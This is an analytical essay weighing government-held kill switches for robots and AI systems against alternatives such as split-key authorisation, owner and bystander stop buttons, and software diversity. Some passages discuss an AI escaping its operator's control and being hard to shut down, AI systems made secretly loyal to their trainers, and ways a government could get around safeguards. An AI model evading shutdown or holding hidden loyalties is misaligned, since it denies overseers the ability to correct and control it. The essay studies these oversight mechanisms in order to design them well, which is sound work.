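In October, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen complained that lawmakers had not made clear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off or when. The first point is hardly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the Secretary. The other two are stronger, because the Secretary would regularly revise what the act covers and could read "loss of control" very broadly. An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, makes a similar complaint about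 official discretion. It adds that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, because a cheap model can be good at hacking and an expensive one may be harmless.

The same article compares the act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The comparison is weak for AI models that run on a company's servers, because the company can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June. It would be stronger for a law that required a new remote receiver in every robot.

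Lieu answers that the government will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has written rules. In June the government had to improvise with trade law, which offered no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. This is the best argument for the bill. Rozenshtein, who isn't sponsoring any bill, also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

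Some of Lieu's other arguments are weaker. Lieu says the response would start with restrictions and move to a shutdown only if they were not enough. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider such a graduated system when writing rules, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate. Lieu compares the switch to those in factories, jet skis and iPhones, but the owner or operator usually controls those. Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, which is a different question from whether a government official should be able to order a shutdown.

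The bill also does not limit the use of export controls against AI models. If a Secretary could not show that an incident had occurred, the Commerce Department could still send another export-control letter. A law meant to replace improvised shutdowns with a clear process would have to make that process the only one allowed.

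## What could bind the holder of the switch?

Safeguards on a kill switch have to work against two kinds of government. One obeys its own laws, but its officials can panic, make mistakes or stretch a power beyond its intended purpose. The other ignores or rewrites the law. Courts, published records and compensation can do a lot to restrain a law-abiding government. Against a lawless one, a safeguard helps only if the machines enforce it or if the government needs help from someone it doesn't control.

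### Asking a judge

If the holder needed court approval, officials would have to show a judge their evidence before stopping anyone's machines. This should block the weakest pretexts, but even a hearing within the hour would come too late for an attack that lasts an hour. A sensible compromise is to let officials act first and make the order lapse after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it. The government would then have to justify the stop, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the company has to appeal while its system stays off.

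American officials who want to stop an AI system already face legal delays. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that if an AI escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might also struggle to find the hardware, or discover that it had backup power. The paper criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would do it.

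A built-in switch on robots would let officials carry out an order in minutes, removing the practical obstacles that now slow down a bad decision. Court approval would therefore matter more than it does today.

### Time limits, and a way around them

An order with automatic expiry ends on a set date, and the machine can then restart without anyone's permission. (With an expiring permission, the machine stops when the permission runs out.) The safety chip could enforce the order's expiry. If the chip rejected any order longer than three days and accepted at most three orders in any 30 days, a government could keep a given van off the road for no more than nine days in any 30. A van that still had an attacker's software on it should restart only under manual control.

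These limits would protect a taxi driver's income fairly well, but they would do nothing to prevent a self-coup, because the leader might need the switch for only one night.

Expiring permissions also create a loophole in almost every rule about orders. A government can stop a critic's car by failing to renew the car's permission, which leaves no order for a judge to review or a journalist to find. The law could treat a failure to renew as an order, but the agency could blame a computer fault.

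A better solution is to give every machine of the same model the same permission. The agency would sign one short message a day for each model and broadcast it. It could not withhold the message from one owner, and it would not learn which machines were in use. But the agency could not let one stolen robot's permission run out without stopping every other robot of that model.

### Publishing every order

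If the law required the agency to publish its orders, journalists could count them and owners could challenge them. The chip could also enforce publication by rejecting any order without proof that it appears in a public log. Several independent organisations should keep copies of the log, so that an attacker could not block a genuine stop order by taking one copy offline. The log could list machines under scrambled numbers that only their owners would recognise, so that burglars could not use it to find out which security robots are off.

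Publicity probably helps less than its supporters hope. Indian law requires the government to publish its internet shutdown orders, but India still had 65 shutdowns in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish all their research, but he said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

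### Compensation and limits on size

Suppose the government has to pay owners $200 a day for each robot it stops. Halting a million robots for two days would cost $400 million, which should make officials think carefully before issuing a broad order. But stopping 300 lorries belonging to the opposition for a week would cost only $2.1 million, even at $1,000 a day for each lorry. Compensation therefore discourages large mistakes much more than it discourages persecution. It could also make officials hesitate during a real attack, unless the payments came from a separate fund and did not depend on anyone admitting a mistake.

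A limit on the number of machines per order has the same weakness. If each order could stop at most 10,000 machines, officials would need 100 orders to stop a million hijacked robots but only one to stop the 300 lorries.

Restricting how an order describes its targets would be more useful. The chip could accept orders for a model and software version, and reject any that list individual machines. Such orders would work against most mass hijackings, because the attacker usually exploits a flaw in particular software. To stop the 300 lorries, the government would have to stop every lorry running the same software, including those that supply its own supporters. The police would have to catch a single stolen drone some other way.

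Orders that cover an area are harder to judge, because they would help during a local attack but would also let a government stop every vehicle near a protest. The chip could require more signatures for these orders.

### Five holders instead of one

In the simplest version of split authorisation, each robot stores five public keys, one for each holder, and accepts an order only if it carries valid signatures from at least three holders.

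A designer can also divide a single private key among several holders so that any three can recover it. The key is the height of a parabola at zero, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979, using modular arithmetic so that two holders together learn nothing about the key. Once the key is recovered, it exists in one place, where someone could copy it, so separate signatures are safer for a kill switch.

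Suppose each of the five holders has a 20% chance of capture, meaning that a hostile leader bribes, threatens or replaces them. Suppose also that in a real emergency each has a 90% chance of being available and willing to sign, and that the holders are independent of each other. A hostile leader gains the switch by capturing three, four or all five holders. The probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

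The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The same calculation with 90% in place of 20% gives the chance that a valid order succeeds.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a hostile leader gains the switch | Chance that a valid order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Two of five | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% |
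| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

A single holder would have a 20% chance of being captured and a 90% chance of carrying out a valid order, so requiring three out of five holders to agree is better on both counts. Requiring all five makes capture extremely unlikely, but about four in ten valid orders would fail because at least one holder was asleep, unreachable or unconvinced.

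The 90% must be each holder's chance of responding in time. If an order must go out within ten minutes and each holder has a 50% chance of responding by then, the chance that at least three of the five do so is also 50%.

The chip could let any one holder order a 15-minute pause but require three to sign to extend it. Because there is a 67% chance that at least one holder is captured, the chip should accept such a pause only rarely, perhaps once a month. A plotter could not rely on a 15-minute pause to disable rival forces for a night, but the pause could still kill someone in an ambulance.

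### When one leader chooses three of the holders

The calculation depends on the holders being independent. Suppose instead that a president appoints three of the five, and that there is a 20% chance the president turns hostile and the three appointees obey. A hostile president would then have the three signatures needed. Otherwise, only the other two holders could be captured, which isn't enough. The chance of capture is therefore 20%, the same as with one holder.

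Requiring four signatures would reduce this to 7.2%, because a hostile president would also need one of the two independent holders. But with four independent holders it would have been 0.7%. If the president appointed only two of the five holders and the rule required three signatures, the figure would be about 10%.

A coup or an invasion could also capture all five holders at once. If the chance of that is 5%, the chance of capture under the three-signature rule rises from 5.8% to 10.5%. Requiring all five signatures would still leave a 5% chance of capture, and valid orders would succeed only 59% of the time.

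The holders should therefore come from institutions that are hard to take over at the same time, such as a court, the opposition in parliament and a regional government, and should keep their keys in different cities. Kokotajlo similarly suggests having the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions about AI, but hasn't worked out the details.

The chips could also protect the appointments by accepting a new holder's key only when four of the five existing holders had signed it. A president could still dismiss a holder by decree, but the machines would continue to accept the old holder's signature and reject the replacement's. The president would then have to threaten or arrest the holders, which is harder to present as routine.

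### Who could stop the state's own machines?

A law can require police and army robots to carry the switch without giving anyone a realistic way to use it against the government. If three of the five holders must sign to use the switch and the president controls three of them, the other two cannot shut down the president's forces.

Different machines may need different switch holders. Stopping the robots that guard parliament could require parliament's signature, while stopping the national police's robots could require approval from a court and several regions but not from the president. The risk that an enemy steals the keys may justify leaving the switch out of drones that defend the border, but it is a weaker reason to leave it out of robots that patrol the country's own streets.

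Forethought proposes dividing control of military AI more generally, so that armed forces buy systems from several independent suppliers and no single person directs enough of them to stage a coup. With several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not spread to the whole army.

A single kill switch for all the robots could undo this protection. Suppose five commanders each direct a fifth of the army's robots. A commander planning a coup would normally have to worry about the other four, but one who also controlled the switch could disable their robots just before the coup. A country that divides its robots among several commanders should also divide the switches.

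Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and wants several independent groups to test whether they do. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. It also thinks even powerful people should support the protections if they don't know who will end up in charge. This is a good reason to write the rules well before an election, when every party thinks it could lose.

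### A switch held by a rival country

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would give each superpower a switch over the other's AI chips. Its Plan A recommends that the United States and China delay *superintelligence*, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. As a last resort, either country could put the other's new data centres out of action, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

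Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes two ways to do it. American chips could need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips one from the United States, so either country could stop the other's chips by withholding the code. In case someone cheated the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival's troops could reach them. The owners would presumably destroy the chips themselves if they were about to lose the data centres.

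A country that used the switch would suffer badly, because the other side would probably retaliate. Kokotajlo wants it to work this way, so that neither country could threaten the other's computers over a tariff, but each would be willing to act if it feared something worse than losing its own. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%.

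The codes Kokotajlo describes go to chips, not robots, though robots that depended on a halted data centre would stop too. Plan A controls robots mainly by limiting how many each country builds and by confining AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. In the scenario, the American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs around $200,000. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scheme, says that each country could easily destroy the other's zones, including the robots and chip factories there. That power is much cruder than the ability to make a delivery robot brake.

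Forethought doubts that either country would use these powers. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, a country would have to use its powers even though it expected to lose its own data centres and, eventually, most of its robots and factories. The country that broke the deal might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would remove the people who might notice a false alarm.

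More countries would make the arrangement harder to manage. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone uses the switch. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a Chinese company's research until China agrees to ban such work if the United States does too. The critique also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a panel of experts would have to agree that an AI project had become dangerous. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated adding more structure, and that even this loose arrangement would be significantly better than no deal.

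A mass hijacking of robots would be easier to recognise than dangerous AI research, so this part of the criticism is weaker for a robot switch. But a rival country would be a poor protector of another country's citizens. China would have little reason to stop American police robots from breaking up a protest in Chicago, but it might well want to stop American lorries during a war. The US government has already banned new foreign-made robots, partly because it fears that kind of control.

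Giving a foreign body only one of the five keys would be safer. It could not stop the machines alone, and a hostile president could not dismiss it. But it might refuse to help in a real emergency, especially if its own government was behind an attack.

Plan A would eventually give the most dangerous powers to an AI. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) explains that, from around 2040, humans would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse a coup leader's order to launch them. An AI that held a kill switch could also check a stop order within seconds and would not need to sleep. The plan hands over such powers only once people are very certain that the AI shares human values. Until then, giving an AI the switch could just move the risk of abuse from the government to whoever trained the AI, since they might have made it secretly loyal to them.

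### A switch held by the United Nations

Zittrain suggests that the UN Security Council could hold the switch for captured weapons, which would avoid relying on one rival. A resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. These five would therefore resemble a panel of holders who must all agree, except that they may abstain.

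If each of the Security Council's five permanent members independently had a 90% chance of letting a valid order through, all five would do so 59% of the time, as in the earlier table. But the members aren't independent, and the chance would be close to zero if one of them or a close ally was behind the attack. A permanent member could also veto any order against its own police robots, so the Council would be least useful against the most powerful governments.

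A benefit of the veto is that nobody could use the switch against a country for a bad reason unless all five permanent members allowed it. A country without a veto would still have to trust at least one of them to object.

Governments have found it very hard to agree on much weaker rules for weapons. Fortune (2021) reported that a UN committee had debated autonomous weapons for eight years and could agree only to keep talking. The committee worked by consensus, and the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the states that opposed binding restrictions. *U.N.-Sponsored Talks on Killer Robots Rules Achieve No Result* (Pearl, 2026) reports that another UN meeting in Geneva ended five years later with no binding rules and an agreement to continue talks through 2028.

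Both groups were trying to agree on general rules, not responding to an attack, so their record doesn't show how quickly the Security Council could act in an emergency. It does suggest that governments would be reluctant to let an international body switch off their weapons. They might accept giving such a body a smaller role, such as keeping a copy of the public log that no national government could delete.

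### If the government can change the design

The table shows which safeguards the hardware can enforce and how a lawless government might respond.

| Safeguard | What enforces it | How a lawless government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval | Law, or the chip if it requires the court's signature | Replace or threaten the judge |
| Automatic expiry | Chip | Use the switch on one decisive night |
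| Public log | Chip | Publish the order and carry on |
| Compensation | Law alone | Refuse to pay |
| No orders against individual machines | Chip | Stop everyone who has the same model |
| No updates through the stop channel | The chip's wiring | Use the makers' own update channels |
| Switches in the state's own machines | Mostly law, since the state chooses what to buy | Buy machines without a switch |
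| Split authorisation | Chip | Appoint or arrest enough holders |

The ban on updates is the easiest rule to build in, because the safety chip needs no connection that could change the main computer's software. Without one, even a government that controlled all five holders could use the chip only to stop the robot.

None of these safeguards would survive a government that controlled the makers for long enough, because it could order the makers to fit a different chip in every new machine. If machines last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year, 40% would have the new chip after a four-year term and 60% would still follow the old rules. If machines last only four years, all of them could have the new chip by the end of the term. Rules that nobody can change after a machine leaves the factory would therefore only delay such a government, and they also make flaws in the chip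 hard to repair.

A government could bypass the chip much faster by ordering a maker to send out a software update that makes the robot's main computer obey a secret stop command. The government could then stop the robot without the three signatures that the safety chip still requires.

The safeguards therefore have to cover the makers' updates as well as the official switch. Machines could be built to reject any update that an independent body had not also signed, or to let owners refuse updates. Either rule would slow urgent security patches. Buying from a foreign maker would put updates beyond the direct reach of the owner's government, but within reach of the maker's government.

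The makers would also need engineers to carry out a secret order, and some of those engineers might warn the public. If 50 people had to know about the order and each independently had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. The risk of a leak would not restrain a government that felt secure enough to give the order openly.

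## Can the same safety be had without a central switch?

Several other measures would limit the harm from the hijacked delivery robots without creating a central switch that a hostile government could seize. Makers can build slower robots, owners can keep their own stop buttons, and passers-by can stop the robot in front of them. None of these would halt every robot in the city at once.

| Measure | Effect on the hijacked delivery robots | Who gains power | Main cost |
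|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, simpler robots | Each robot does less harm | Nobody | Less useful robots |
| Security standards | Fewer hijackings | The regulator, slightly | Testing and slower updates |
| Owner's stop | Halts one fleet, if staff notice in time | Each owner | A separate radio link and chip |
| Maker's stop | Halts one make, if the maker still has control | Each maker | The same, plus staff on call |
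| Bystander's stop | Halts robots that people can reach | Anyone nearby | Pranks and vandalism |
| Varied software | Confines a flaw to one make | Nobody | Repeated engineering work |
| Manual arming | None, because the robots are unarmed | Soldiers on site | Slower weapons |
| Outside defences | Protect chosen places | Whoever runs the equipment | Equipment at every site |

### RAND's pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND arrange the protections for robots as a pyramid with three levels.

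Safety without a central switch starts with the robot's design. A robot should cope with traffic, bad weather and people. If it breaks down, it should lose its abilities gradually and wait somewhere harmless, such as the side of a road. Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide* describes a research robot that is smaller and lighter than earlier ones of its kind, with joints that can stop on contact. The low weight is the better protection against hijackers, who might rewrite the software that reacts to contact but can't make the robot heavier. Low gearing could cap a delivery robot's speed regardless of its software. Halving the top speed cuts the energy of a collision by three quarters, but it can double the delivery time.

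The middle level is security, or protection against tampering and hacking. The RAND team would require set levels of it by law. One of their example rules is that robots take new software only at charging stations. The delivery robots would then pick up the malicious update over a day or so as they came in to charge, and the company might notice that the first hundred were misbehaving. A patient attacker could get around this by programming the robots to behave normally until noon on Friday.

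Laws and incentives form the top level, including liability for makers and sellers, compulsory standards and bans. Perlo and colleagues also recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who pays when a robot hurts someone. The RAND team would ban weapons on civilian robots. They also suggest banning fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk. They think robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and a powerful onboard AI might also need to be banned from some sensitive places.

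The RAND team also want designers to favour specialised machines and justify every extra ability. A delivery robot without arms, for example, can't open a gas valve.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that few, if any, restrictions of this kind come without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. A hospital that could have bought one type of humanoid might need separate machines to lift patients, carry laundry and clean floors. Inspectors would struggle to check so many robots, and a company could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. The RAND team include remote shutdown among their example rules and don't present the pyramid as a substitute for it. But a government could adopt the rest of the pyramid without remote shutdown.

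### Stops that owners and makers hold

Companies often already have people watching their delivery robots. One robot in Seoul covers 99.2% of its route alone, but remote staff still steer it over crossings and free it when it gets stuck, as Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. One person may watch twenty robots or more. At twenty each, 250 people would watch a fleet of 5,000. If each person stopped their robots one at a time, taking five seconds per robot, they could together halt the whole fleet in under two minutes.

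In the city attack, however, the staff's commands would pass through servers the company no longer controls. An owner's stop would therefore need its own radio link and its own chip on the robot, much like the government's version, but only the owner would have the key.

The robot in the University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* has a wireless stop button and also halts if the button loses its connection. The connection is in effect the owner's permission for the robot to run, and it expires very quickly unless renewed. If it fails, only that owner's robots halt, not the whole country's.

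The same instructions show that such a stop can be annoying, since someone stepping too close may trigger it even when the robot is standing still. They also warn that a robot may head for its previous destination as soon as someone restarts it, which would be dangerous if a hijacker had sent it toward a crowd.

Households can't watch their robots all day, so they would depend mostly on the maker. If ten makers each had 100,000 robots and a 70% chance of stopping their own in time, and a central agency had a 70% chance of stopping all one million, both arrangements would stop 700,000 robots on average. But the agency would have a 30% chance of stopping none, while the chance of all ten makers failing would be about six in a million if their failures were independent. A surprise attack on every make at once would probably catch several makers unprepared for the same reasons, so the real advantage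 of separate makers is smaller.

There would also be only a 3% chance that every maker succeeded, so some hijacked robots would almost certainly keep running. This is the main weakness of separate stops in a fast attack across many makes. Each company has to notice the attack, find someone with authority and use a stop that works, and the slowest company may take hours.

### Can the state just take over the makers' switches?

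A government may not need its own kill switch, because it can order the makers to use theirs. The US government's export control order to Anthropic in June had much the same effect. Banning government-held switches while every maker kept its own could therefore achieve less than critics hope.

Ten companies are still harder to command than one agency, so having separate makers protects fairly well against mass shutdowns, though poorly against persecution. If each company had an independent 30% chance of refusing, suing or telling the press, the chance that at least one would do so is 97%, and a secret order to stop every van in the country would probably come out. To stop one critic's van, the government would need only the company that made it, and the chance of resistance would fall to 30%.

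Makers could design machines so that a remote stop requires a key that the owner creates during setup. The government would then have to get the key from the owner or make the maker remove the requirement with a software update. Owners would therefore need a say over updates as well, which would slow security patches.

Leaving the switches with makers also gives those companies power. Perlo and colleagues warn that the spread of robots could rapidly concentrate economic power in the firms that own them, and might even help someone carry out a coup. An owner's key would limit the makers as well as the state.

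### A robot that strangers can stop

ThreeHalves, Satyress' four-legged rescue robot, is designed so that strangers can stop it without any network. It is just under seven feet tall (about two metres) and weighs 240 pounds (109 kilograms). According to The Debrief's interview with the company, *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top*, a bystander could press the stop button on the robot's stomach, or lock all its joints by piercing an air tank in its chest or on its back with a knife or a bullet.

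Satyress told The Debrief that no software or control system can be guaranteed never to fail, so it wanted a way to lock the robot from a distance without wrecking it. The robot's horns slow it down in standard doorways, and larger ones would keep it out altogether. Satyress also plans for a person to control the robot from within sight and doesn't intend to give it much autonomy. A robot that works this way has little need for an internet connection, and leaving it out would remove the easiest route to a mass hijacking.

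Nobody has shown that the stops work on a complete robot. According to Fox Weather's *Meet Threehalves*, two people are building it as a side project and are still developing the bottom half. A commercial version is more than two years away. Locking the joints also wouldn't necessarily stop a petrol chainsaw, and a bullet that misses the tank may hit a person. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* points out that shooting a malfunctioning robot might also be illegal.

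For delivery robots, a simple button on each machine would work better than a central switch. If a robot is driving into pedestrians, people nearby can press the button without waiting for an official. The button should cut the motors without going through the robot's computer, which may have been hijacked. It should also let people push the robot aside, since a robot with locked wheels could still block an ambulance.

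Hijackers would find a mechanical stop button hard to disable, because they nearly always work from a distance and can't jam it or glue it down. In the new public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, only 8 of 1,134 assessed flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

The button has to be somewhere people can reach safely, and nobody can reach one on a lorry moving at 100 kilometres per hour or a drone overhead. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for a four-legged robot, shows the button on the rear and tells users to allow about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground. Someone facing a hostile robot would have to get behind it first. Humanoids are even harder to stop safely, because a two-legged robot may fall on the person who cuts its power. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, from a company that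 sells robot safety technology, says that no standard safety design exists for humanoids yet.

People would misuse the buttons too. *Delivery robots are under attack* (2026), an episode of Kim Komando's show, mentions that people already kick and block the robots. If pranksters stopped 2% of a fleet of 5,000 every day, staff would have to deal with 100 stops daily. That would be expensive, but each prank would affect only one robot, and the prankster would have to be there in person.

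A stop button that any bystander can press could also restrain the state if police robots had to carry one. Satyress' founder says that police forces have asked about using ThreeHalves, according to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs*. Police would have good reason to want the buttons removed, since a suspect could press them. But working buttons would give a crowd some protection against robots carrying out an unlawful order, whereas a central switch would protect the crowd only if its holder chose to stop the robots.

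### Different software in different robots

If every make of robot runs different software, one flaw can't let an attacker take over all of them. The benefit depends heavily on how easily attackers can find new flaws. An attacker with a 20% chance of breaking into each of ten makes has about a one in ten million chance of breaking into all ten. If the chance for each make rises to 80%, the chance for all ten rises to 11%.

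AI is making it easier to attack machines of many different designs. In 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI tool, under human supervision, to examine a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, each from a different maker. The tool found 38 flaws. The researchers estimate that it worked three to five times faster than human experts, though they didn't measure this under controlled conditions. All three machines were fairly easy targets even though they came from different makers, so variety protects much better when each design is also secure.

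The calculation assumes that the makes fail independently, but robots from different companies often share chips, cloud services or free software. Varying more of these parts would cost money and create more code to maintain, which small companies might maintain badly. A regulator could instead focus on the few parts that can move the robot or change its software.

### Weapons and defences from outside

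For weapons, a simple alternative is to require a person on site to arm them. *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, an essay in the AI Horizon newsletter, argues for banning both autonomous and remote-controlled weapons, because an AI that is good at hacking could take over either kind. If governments won't agree to a ban, it recommends small arsenals, stricter oversight of purchases and manual arming.

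A rule might, for example, require a soldier to insert a physical plug before a drone could release its bomb. Someone who hijacked a thousand stored drones over a network then couldn't release their bombs. The rule would also preserve a check on coups, because a leader would need soldiers willing to arm the weapons. But it wouldn't stop someone from using a drone they hijacked after it was armed, and anyone who captured an arsenal would also get the plugs unless soldiers stored them elsewhere.

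Armies will object, as the essay predicts, that their systems are secure and that their enemies won't accept the same limits. The second objection is stronger, because an army that arms every drone by hand may react too slowly to a surprise attack. Manual arming seems easiest to accept for weapons usually kept in storage, and hardest for air defences that must fire within seconds.

Defences outside the machine could protect particular places. Vermeer and colleagues suggest radio transmitters that signal robots to keep away, for instance to keep drones clear of oil refineries. An ambulance could carry one to clear its path. But the hijacked delivery robots might ignore the signal unless a separate chip enforced it, and that chip would be a small kill switch. Police could then use transmitters to keep a protest's supply vans out of a square, though they would have to bring the equipment there,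 and vans elsewhere would keep running.

Steel posts can block a robot however it is programmed, and they give nobody new power over it. They can protect a school entrance, but not every pavement in a city. Jamming would do little in this case, because the robots already carry the attacker's software and no longer need instructions.

### What would a central switch still add?

The alternatives do not fully cover an attack that hits many makes at once, lasts for hours and involves machines that people can't approach. A central agency could send one stop order while some makers were still trying to understand what had happened. A central switch would be most useful against hijacked lorries and large drones, or if a hostile maker refused to stop its own machines.

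A voluntary scheme could provide some of the safety of a central switch. The agency would broadcast a signed warning, and owners would decide in advance whether their machines should stop when they received it. A delivery company might agree, while a hospital might exclude the robots that lift patients. Owners could withdraw if the agency abused their trust. A hostile government could still pressure owners to join or make joining a condition of a licence, so the law would need to protect their choice.

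A compulsory switch is worth less the better the alternatives work. In the earlier estimate, the switch prevented 3 units of harm, and a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the risk of tyranny cancelled that benefit. If other measures had already halved the harm from attacks, the switch would prevent only 1.5 units, and a rise of 0.15 points would cancel the benefit.

This assumes that the remaining attacks resemble the original ones. If they are mostly over within an hour, the switch prevents 2.5% of what is left, and an added risk of 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000, cancels the benefit. If they last a day, the switch prevents 48%, and it takes an added risk of 0.24 percentage points to cancel the benefit.

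For delivery robots, the lower figure is probably closer. People can walk up to them, so owners and bystanders would stop most of the slow attacks. The rest would be fast attacks, which a central switch also handles badly. A compulsory switch on these robots therefore seems to add too little to justify its risks. The case is stronger for heavy lorries and large drones, because a button on the machine is useless at speed and one failure can kill many people. But many of their owners are companies that could run their own independent stops, so a government should require those first and measure how many machines they fail to halt.
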